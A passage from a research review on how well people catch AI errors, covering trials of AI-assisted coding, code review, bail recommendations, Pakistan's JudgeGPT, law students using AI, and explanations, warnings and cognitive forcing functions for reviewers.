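People who review AI output face a similar problem because, like the cardiologists who used AMIE, they can't report errors they never noticed. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of the practitioners surveyed said they always or often verify AI-generated code. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how many errors they find, and METR's result is a reason not to rely on their own estimates of that number. The comparison with METR is partly an analogy, because its developers misjudged their speed and nobody asked them how many errors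 they had caught.

The trial does give some idea of how much work checking takes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time. They could not easily save time by lowering their standards, because another developer typically reviewed each pull request. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality between pull requests written with and without AI.

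The slowdown occurred with the AI tools available from February to June 2025, among developers who knew their very large projects unusually well. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, although a follow-up experiment could not measure the gain reliably.

### Security flaws in the finished code

Security experiments test more directly whether people let the AI's mistakes through. The AI coding assistants of the early 2020s made many mistakes. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a test in which GitHub Copilot, one of the first such assistants, wrote 1,689 programs for scenarios chosen for their security risks, and about 40% were vulnerable.

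The same paper summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues, published in 2023, in which people worked on security-related tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. People's confidence was also a poor guide to their results in METR's trial.

Like other access trials, the experiment can't show how often people noticed the AI's mistakes. To measure that, researchers would have to record each insecure suggestion and check whether it remained in the final program.

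The result of such an experiment also depends heavily on the task. If most programmers would make a certain mistake on their own, an assistant that makes it equally often will look harmless, even if nobody catches the mistake. The same assistant will look dangerous on a task where most programmers would have looked up a safe method. Another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, used low-level code, which manages a computer's memory directly. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes it as showing the conditions under which assistants affect vulnerabilities. Two experiments like these can have different results without contradicting each other, and neither would give a general figure for how much AI harms security.

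Programmers who know about a security risk may not act on it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers who used AI assistants on tasks with security risks. None mentioned security in their first request to the AI, even those who had just explained the relevant danger in an interview. The study was small and had no comparison group, and an engineer who leaves security out of the first request may still check for it later.

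### Catching planted errors, and changing other people's code

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, came closer to measuring a catch rate. They planted 48 problems in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT. For the rest, they started from a review that pointed out every planted problem, which the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as the work of an AI.

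The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT's review raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had pointed to. When they started from its review, they found more minor problems than they did unaided, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. They saved no time, even with the review that listed every planted problem, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

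This suggests that an AI's comments can narrow a reviewer's search as well as help it. A developer who looks only where the AI points will miss the worst bug if the AI does. The evidence is fairly thin, though. Only about 14 of the 48 planted problems affected what the program did (the rest were problems like duplicated code or misleading documentation), so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement in catching serious errors. The AI also acted as a second reviewer, so the results do not show how well people check code that an AI wrote.

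An error trial could answer that question. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written pull requests.

Some defects leave a program working but make it harder for the next person to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested for these in a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some participants first added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each new participant one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. If using AI had left such defects, the participants extending the AI-assisted programs should have worked more slowly or written worse code.

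Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in time or quality. This is some reassurance that developers who used AI did not pass on worse code, at least on a task of this size. But the study measured quality with an automatic score for features that make code hard to read, and such a score can miss a security hole or a wrong calculation. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when people mostly used AI for suggestions and chat, before agents that write most of a program were common.

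### Do people understand code that an agent wrote?

A reviewer who doesn't understand the code can do little more than run the tests. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned computer science students to build a small web game with one of two AI tools, and analysed results from 54 of them. One tool was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own programs.

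Students with the agent built better games and finished sooner, but they understood their code much less well, even though the agent had shown them each edit for approval and summarised what it had done. The difference in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. Among these students, novices handed in code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood it less, so a manager could not have told from the code which students were able to check it.

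Unlike METR's developers, these students seem to have judged themselves correctly. They said they understood their code less well when they used the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy. This suggests that people can report accurately on their own work and still may not act on what they report.

It is less certain how much the loss of understanding would harm a review. Some of the questions tested whether students remembered what was in their code, which a reviewer can normally see on the screen. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was the type that asked how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which is probably closest to the reasoning a reviewer needs to find a bug.

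In a second task, the students had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did not do much better, although they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse. This result needs caution because the agent had affected the quality of the first version. Comparing students with equally good first versions would match weaker students who had the agent with stronger students who did not, which undoes the balance created by random assignment.

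### Learning to debug with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether people who use AI acquire the skill to check it. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with the library, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code, and debugging (finding and explaining errors).

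The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant did help people finish the work, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

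The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Reviewers need debugging skills to notice that an AI's code is wrong and work out why. But the comparison by question type was not preregistered, and each type had only a few questions, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

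The overall result is stronger but not settled. Its p-value is 0.010, above Kelly and colleagues' threshold of 0.005. An earlier pilot with 20 people found a gap in the same direction, with a p-value of 0.003.

Participants chose how to use the assistant. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors averaged 24%. This difference does not establish that asking only about concepts protects learning, because people who do so may already be more curious or more skilled. A safeguard trial could test whether it does by randomly assigning some people to an assistant that explains but does not write code.

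The pilots also showed that it has become difficult to keep a control group from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, stricter instructions lowered this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure the control group complied. Undetected AI use in the control group would have shrunk the gap between the groups. Balepur and colleagues gave their control group a limited chatbot partly to avoid this problem.

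The trial measured how well people learned a new library in about an hour. Participants were not asked to review an AI's code, and the trial does not show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. It is most relevant to cases like that of the developer who shipped a feature in Go, where someone is supposed to check code in a language or library they have used only with AI.

### Twice as many pull requests

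Trials with 50 people and a one-hour task cannot show how review changes when a whole company starts to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer.

| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
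| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company met its goal after ten months, but pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more pull requests without comment.

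The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign that developers followed AI-written changes with an unusual number of fixes. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If human review had been catching many serious errors, one might expect more bad code to have got through and more changes to have been undone later.

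The flat revert rate has several possible explanations, with very different implications for human oversight. The human reviews that disappeared may never have caught many errors. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that humans used to catch. The AI may have written code with fewer errors, or the company may have labelled mainly its safer changes as AI-written. Errors may also have got through unnoticed, because a team reverts a change only after somebody finds the problem, and fewer people were now reading the code.

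Other figures fit more than one of these explanations. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They also warn that measures based on reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, service failures and maintenance problems.

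This study was not randomized. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the shift to automated review reached everyone at about the same time. The study therefore has no comparison group of similar developers whose code still got the old level of human review. It provides good evidence that code at this company got less human review as output grew, but much weaker evidence about which problems got through as a result.

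Other organisations are probably reviewing less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for pull requests that used AI and by 54% for the others. Pull requests that used AI were also typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get any human review. When He and colleagues compared AI-written and other changes by the same developer in the same month, they found no such gap, so part of the 8 points may reflect who uses AI and for what kind of work.

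A company could learn much more by randomly choosing which pull requests get a human reviewer in addition to the automated one, then counting the defects found in each group over the following months. This company already merges about a third of its pull requests without human review, so the trial would mainly require choosing those pull requests at random.

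## What have trials with judges and lawyers shown?

Researchers can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right or a program works, but a judge's decision can make this impossible. If a judge jails someone until trial, nobody sees what that person would have done if released, so nobody can tell whether the decision was a mistake. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found a partial solution to this problem and used it to analyse a randomized trial on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin.

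At a first hearing there, the judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail, which the person must pay to go free. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The PSA is far simpler than an LLM, but the judge still must decide when to follow it and when to override it.

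For each of 1,891 cases, chance decided whether the judge saw the PSA's ratings and recommendation. The same judge decided cases in both groups.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
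| All cases with cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation moved decisions towards it by about 5.6 percentage points but hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, because changes towards and away from cash bail nearly cancelled out. The table doesn't show whether the decisions got better.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A judge deciding bail can make two kinds of mistake. One is to release somebody who then commits a new crime, which the court can observe. The other is to set cash bail for somebody who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The court cannot observe this second mistake, because it never sees how the person would have behaved without cash bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

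Randomization solves part of it. Here is an imaginary trial with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

The first row shows 20 fewer visible mistakes. The invisible mistakes can be compared using *N*, the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. In the group with the recommendation hidden, 600 of these people got a signature bond, so *N* − 600 got needless cash bail. In the group with the recommendation shown, *N* − 610 did. Needless cash bail therefore fell by 10, whatever *N* is, and the judge made 30 fewer mistakes in total.

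The method therefore gives the difference in the number of mistakes between the two groups, but not the number in either. It assumes that the recommendation affects arrested people only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told people their scores and this changed how they behaved. It also assumes no carry-over between cases, which would be false if judges learned which facts raise the score and applied that knowledge when the score was hidden.

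In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake or in the total. Even the best rule they found for choosing in which cases to show the recommendation lowered the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point. They analysed interim data from around 40% of the cases enrolled and present the results as an illustration of the method. A small benefit or harm may still appear in the full data.

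### The score without a judge

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone. But the PSA produced a recommendation in every case, so the researchers could ask what would have happened if the court had followed it.

When the judge and the PSA agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect the comparison. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the person's later behaviour shows which of them was right. But when the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, we can't observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. These cases made up 9.4% of the group with the recommendation hidden. The judge was right in all of them if every one of these people would have committed a new crime, and the PSA was right in all of them if none would have. On these figures alone, the difference between the judge's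 error rate and the PSA's could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide.

Randomization narrows the range to about 15 points or less. Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation set cash bail against it in only 7.4% of cases, so the court observed the behaviour of more people for whom the PSA had recommended a signature bond. Because both groups contain the same mix of people, this information also applies to the group whose judges did not see the recommendation.

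That was narrow enough to show that following the PSA every time would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. For releases followed by a new crime, the two generally did not differ significantly. Which is better overall depends on how bad one considers each mistake. With new crimes as the outcome, the judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. If the two mistakes count equally, the data don't show which is better.

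An earlier and longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports the same analysis for other outcomes. For new violent crimes, the judge was clearly better even if needless cash bail is considered only 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by such a crime. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting. The researchers also gave the facts of each case to Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024. Its decisions would also have led to more needless cash bail.

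The lung pathologists described earlier were less accurate than the AI they were checking. The Wisconsin judge, by contrast, improved on the PSA's recommendations, at least in avoiding needless cash bail, but the PSA did not measurably help the judge. Part of the PSA's disadvantage may come from its threshold, since it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. A score can rank people by risk quite well and still lead to much needless cash bail if the court sets the cut-off too low.

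### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges make better bail decisions than an algorithm when they override it. The study was not a randomized trial. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a stricter cut-off could not explain the result. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better.

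The study relies on the fact that courts often assign cases to judges without regard to the defendant. If two judges receive the same mix of defendants and one releases more of them, the extra releases provide information about people whom the stricter judge would have detained. The more people a judge releases, the closer that judge's results come to showing how all defendants would behave. Researchers can extend this pattern to an imaginary judge who releases everybody, and then estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the study as the work closest to their own, and place it among several that use differences between strict and lenient judges.

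This requires three assumptions. First, the assignment of cases must be as good as random, which researchers can check only for the characteristics they have recorded. Second, a judge must affect defendants' later behaviour only through the decision to release them. This assumption fails if lenient judges also attach different conditions to release. Third, the pattern must continue beyond the most lenient judge, although nobody has observed how the people whom even that judge detains would behave if released. A trial like the one in Wisconsin does not need the first or third assumption.

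Unlike the Wisconsin analysis, the study compares individual judges. An average over all judges would have hidden the 10% whose overrides improved on the algorithm. This suggests that it may matter a good deal who in a court has the power to override. But the study can't show how the same judges would have decided without an algorithm, which is what the Wisconsin trial tested. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different courts and different comparisons.

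### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's courts

A chatbot can affect a ruling in many more ways than a bail recommendation, which has only two possible values, making it easy to see whether the judge followed it. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built for Pakistan's trial courts on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It searches about 129,000 court rulings and statutes before answering, and its footnotes link to the passages it found so that judges can check them.

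The trial included 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, roughly half of the country's trial judges. They had volunteered, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT and verify its answers |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Comparing the second group with the third shows the effect of access, and comparing the first with the second shows what the targeted course adds. Many trials of AI tools provide access and training together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

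Mehmood and colleagues say the targeted course increased use fourfold, but their main estimates imply a larger increase. Compared with judges who had no access, judges given access and the targeted course sent about 212 more prompts and logged in about 56 more times, while judges given access and only the general course sent about 25 more prompts and logged in about 10 more times.

In a later survey, 55% of judges in the group without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI frequently, presumably through public chatbots. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges had found for themselves, rather than with no AI.

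In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, they handed over more of their own work, for example by asking JudgeGPT what the right decision was or having it write the reasoning with little guidance. The targeted course shifted judges' use towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, where answers are harder to verify and LLMs are more likely to invent something.

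This shift probably makes mistakes less likely to reach the judge, but it doesn't show that judges became better at spotting them. In the checking formula, the course may have lowered the AI's error rate *e* by changing the tasks but left the catch rate *c* the same.

### What the district records can show

The trial's best-known result is that courts resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with the median level of exposure, where about 20% of judges had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3% over the average.

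The researchers got this estimate by checking whether districts with a larger share of judges who took the targeted course in March 2024 had a larger increase in resolved cases than other districts. They did not compare the three groups because Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, and the available records end in 2024, before both groups with the general course started in February 2025.

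Only the order in which volunteers went was random, not the number of judges who volunteered in each district. A district with many volunteers tends to have a larger share of trained judges, but it may also have a more energetic chief judge or other reforms under way. Comparing each district with its own past removes constant differences, but not ones that emerged in 2024. The researchers found that districts with high and low exposure were similar beforehand, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

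The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If 20% of judges produced the whole 6.3% rise, they each resolved roughly 30% more cases. That is a large increase for a chatbot they opened once or twice a week on average. Some of the gain could have come from colleagues who learned from the trained judges, but district totals can't show who resolved the extra cases.

The trial's registration, *Courts of Tomorrow* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), lists the quality of judgments as a primary outcome and the number of resolved cases as a secondary outcome, to be studied if the data became available. The result on resolved cases is still informative, but the researchers originally planned to judge the trial by other measures.

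### Why appeals and writing scores say little about oversight

Faster rulings would not be worthwhile if they contained more of the AI's mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues found slightly fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases in districts with more exposure. At typical exposure, the fall was less than 1% of the average rate. It was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once, so it is better treated as no detectable change.

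Even a precise result on appeals would be weak evidence of whether judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Only about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal. People appeal when they have lost, can afford it and expect to win, and many would never notice that a ruling cited a case wrongly. They also appeal rulings that contain no AI mistake. Reversals by a higher court would be more informative, but they may take years.

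The rate also depends on which cases get resolved. If all the additional cases were simple ones that nobody would appeal, the rate would fall from about 19.4 to 18.2 per 1,000 even with no change in the quality of the other rulings. The quality of harder rulings could therefore decline somewhat while the rate hardly moves.

The researchers also used an LLM, GPT-5-mini, to compare the writing in rulings by the same judge from before and after the course. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the targeted course and 42% for judges without access, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The LLM's choices matched those of experienced Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0%).

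So the score seems to capture something lawyers value in a ruling. But a reader who sees only the ruling can't tell whether it describes the evidence correctly, and a fluent argument can rest on a precedent that doesn't exist. The scores also cover only 259 of the 1,559 judges, who had submitted their own rulings as part of the course.

The trial collected records that are better for studying oversight than either of these measures. Its registration describes matching JudgeGPT's text with the rulings each judge wrote. Lawyers could use these records to estimate what share of JudgeGPT's false statements the judges caught, which the published main results don't include.

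### Law students, speed and invented citations

Trials with law students have looked more directly at mistakes in the finished work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, first released in March 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Vincent AI, a product for lawyers, searches legal sources and bases its answers on what it finds. The trial included 127 students from two American law schools, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Each student did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI, and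 the graders did not know which tool, if any, the student had used.

LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent AI both improved quality in four of the six tasks, and that students worked faster on nearly all of them. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports productivity gains of 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI on the tasks where the gain was significant. The published version gives a combined range of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

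Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some additional hallucinations, meaning invented material such as citations to cases that don't exist. Students who used Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as students without AI. The comparison with unaided work is useful because people also cite sources wrongly on their own.

Like other access trials, this one can't show how many mistakes people caught, so it doesn't establish that students checked Vincent AI's output more carefully. Vincent AI may have invented very little, leaving the students almost nothing to catch, or its links to sources may have made checking easier.

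### When everyone revises with AI

A follow-up trial in 2026 tested whether AI weakens students' own reasoning. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 upper-level law students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised the resulting memo. Students with AI did 50% to 70% better on the summary and finished it sooner. Everyone then did the second task without AI, and those who had used it for the summary still did better.

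This seems to conflict with Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which programmers given AI learned less about a new library. The law students' advantage may reflect better understanding, as Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360. But if the students could consult the summaries they had made with AI, they also had better notes. The students who built games with an agent likewise started their second task with better code.

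In the last stage, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Minnesota Law suggests that in these cases AI replaced careful thinking. If so, oversight failed, because the students accepted changes they should have rejected.

Regression to the mean is another, simpler explanation. A grade depends partly on luck, such as which grader read the memo. Students with the highest grades on the first draft were luckier than average, so their next grades would tend to fall even if the revision changed nothing. Low grades would tend to rise for the same reason. Researchers usually guard against this with a control group, but this stage had none because every student revised with AI. It therefore can't show how much of the change came from the AI.

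### Students in place of lawyers

Students are cheaper to recruit than lawyers, and a hundred of them can do the same task under the same conditions. But the results may not hold for lawyers who do this work for clients. An experienced lawyer may recognise a wrong citation because she knows the leading cases in her field, much as very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than beginners did. The students' productivity gains may also be larger than lawyers' would be, since people who already do a task well have less to gain from help.

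A lawyer with a filing due that evening may check an AI's work less than a student in a trial does, because the student has one task at a time and no clients calling. But the lawyer also has a stronger reason to check, since a court can punish the use of invented citations, while a student risks only a lower score. So we can't tell from the trials with students whether practising lawyers catch more or fewer of an AI's mistakes than students do.

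## Do explanations, warnings and AI critiques help people catch errors?

Doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI still followed its bad advice, and JudgeGPT's training course mainly changed what judges used the tool for. Researchers have also tried to improve checking by changing what reviewers see and do while they check. Most of the experiments below are safeguard trials, in which all participants have the AI.

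### Explanations of a biased model

If reviewers can see how an AI reached its answer, they might notice when its reasoning is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a vignette study with 457 clinicians from 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They saw two patients without AI and six with it, and the researchers used a deliberately biased model for three of those six. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the patient's chest X-ray.

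| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations showed that the biased model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet clinicians who saw the explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have made things slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage.

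The study dates from before LLMs were common in hospitals, and it tested only one kind of explanation. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance.

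Some studies of explanations can't measure how often people catch errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so anyone who always agreed with it would have had a perfect score.

### Explanations in words

LLMs explain their answers in sentences, which are easier to follow than a highlighted scan but can also be more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested such explanations with an AI that combined several types of data. People who saw the explanations accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people who did not. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for people without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

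The explanations therefore lowered the false override rate by almost five points without measurably changing the catch rate. That is a benefit, but the researchers warn against reading it as evidence that people got better at telling good advice from bad. The explanations may just have made people more willing to accept whatever the AI suggested.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much larger benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

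| What people saw | Wrong AI answers corrected | Right AI answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Answer and an LLM's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

People who saw an LLM's explanation corrected more of the AI's wrong answers and rejected fewer of its right ones, so the explanation did not simply make them more trusting or more suspicious. The figures are consistent only if the AI would have scored 60% by itself. People who saw only its answer scored lower than that, and people who also saw an LLM's explanation scored higher.

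Explanations may be unusually helpful on LSAT questions, because each question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument. A clinician who is told that an AI relied on a patch of an X-ray can't check its reasoning this way. The AI was also wrong 40% of the time, which gave reviewers far more errors to catch than a more accurate AI would.

Persuasive explanations can also make errors harder to catch. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users were worse at detecting wrong answers when they found the explanation helpful. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the researchers had generated separately from the AI's original reasoning. They gave the lowest to the AI's reasoning traces, the steps it wrote on the way to its answer, which 56.5% of responses called helpful. The study didn't randomize these ratings, though, and people who already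 believe an answer may rate its explanation more generously. Explanations that users found unhelpful were a useful signal, since most of the answers that came with them were wrong and users trusted those answers less.

Links to evidence may help people catch errors better than persuasive arguments do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations increased people's reliance on an LLM, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants overwhelmingly called the underlying evidence the most useful information they had, whether or not they also saw an explanation. But this result reflects their opinions rather than how many errors they caught, and the same paper notes that few people in earlier studies inspected the sources.

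### Warnings about uncertainty

A warning should help reviewers identify which answers need a closer look. In the LSAT experiment, the AI's probabilities did not do this well. People who saw them corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers but also rejected 7.5 points more of the right ones. They seem to have become more suspicious of all the answers. Because right answers outnumbered wrong ones, their accuracy fell slightly.

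The traffic-light ratings in the trial with 72 physicians worked better, perhaps because they came from three LLMs and could add information missing from ChatGPT's recommendation. But the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, so the trial can't separate the effects of the ratings and the accuracy figures.

Even a good warning limits what a reviewer will catch if the reviewer relies on it. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a warning appears on 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A reviewer who checks only the 150 flagged answers has much less to read, and 40% of those answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers. But this reviewer will miss the 40 errors that carry no warning. To find out whether warnings have this effect, a trial has to report catch rates separately for flagged and unflagged errors.

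### Making people think before they accept

People may ignore the content of an explanation and treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, therefore tested cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. They recruited 260 people online and analysed results from 199. Participants saw photos of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with another. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace, and on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong one.

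Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers pooled these three versions of forced reflection and compared them with immediate explanations.

| | Immediate explanation | Forced reflection | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
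| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of AI errors that people caught, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. It made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient on about 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw explanations immediately. Accepting the AI's choice every time would have given 75% accuracy over all the questions, which is higher than any group achieved.

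This trade may still be worthwhile when a missed error does much more harm than a false override. It also requires more effort from users. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but complexity was the only rating significantly worse than for immediate explanations. People were slightly less willing to use the system and trusted it slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance.

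Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forced reflection on longer work. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained a seeded error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

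In the trial by Ghosh and colleagues, no group differed significantly from the control group in how often it accepted faulty work, so the trial does not show that forced reflection helps. People who answered the questions about assumptions did accept faulty work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if questions, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group that answered both sets of questions rated them most helpful but did not catch significantly more errors than the other groups.

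A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the main result. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of a correct verdict (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). This may be a mistake. The analysis ranks all four groups in the reverse of their order in the raw results, and it shows people doing better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, although they actually did worse. Both reversals would occur if correct and wrong verdicts had been swapped in the model. In that case, the questions about assumptions roughly doubled the odds of a correct verdict.

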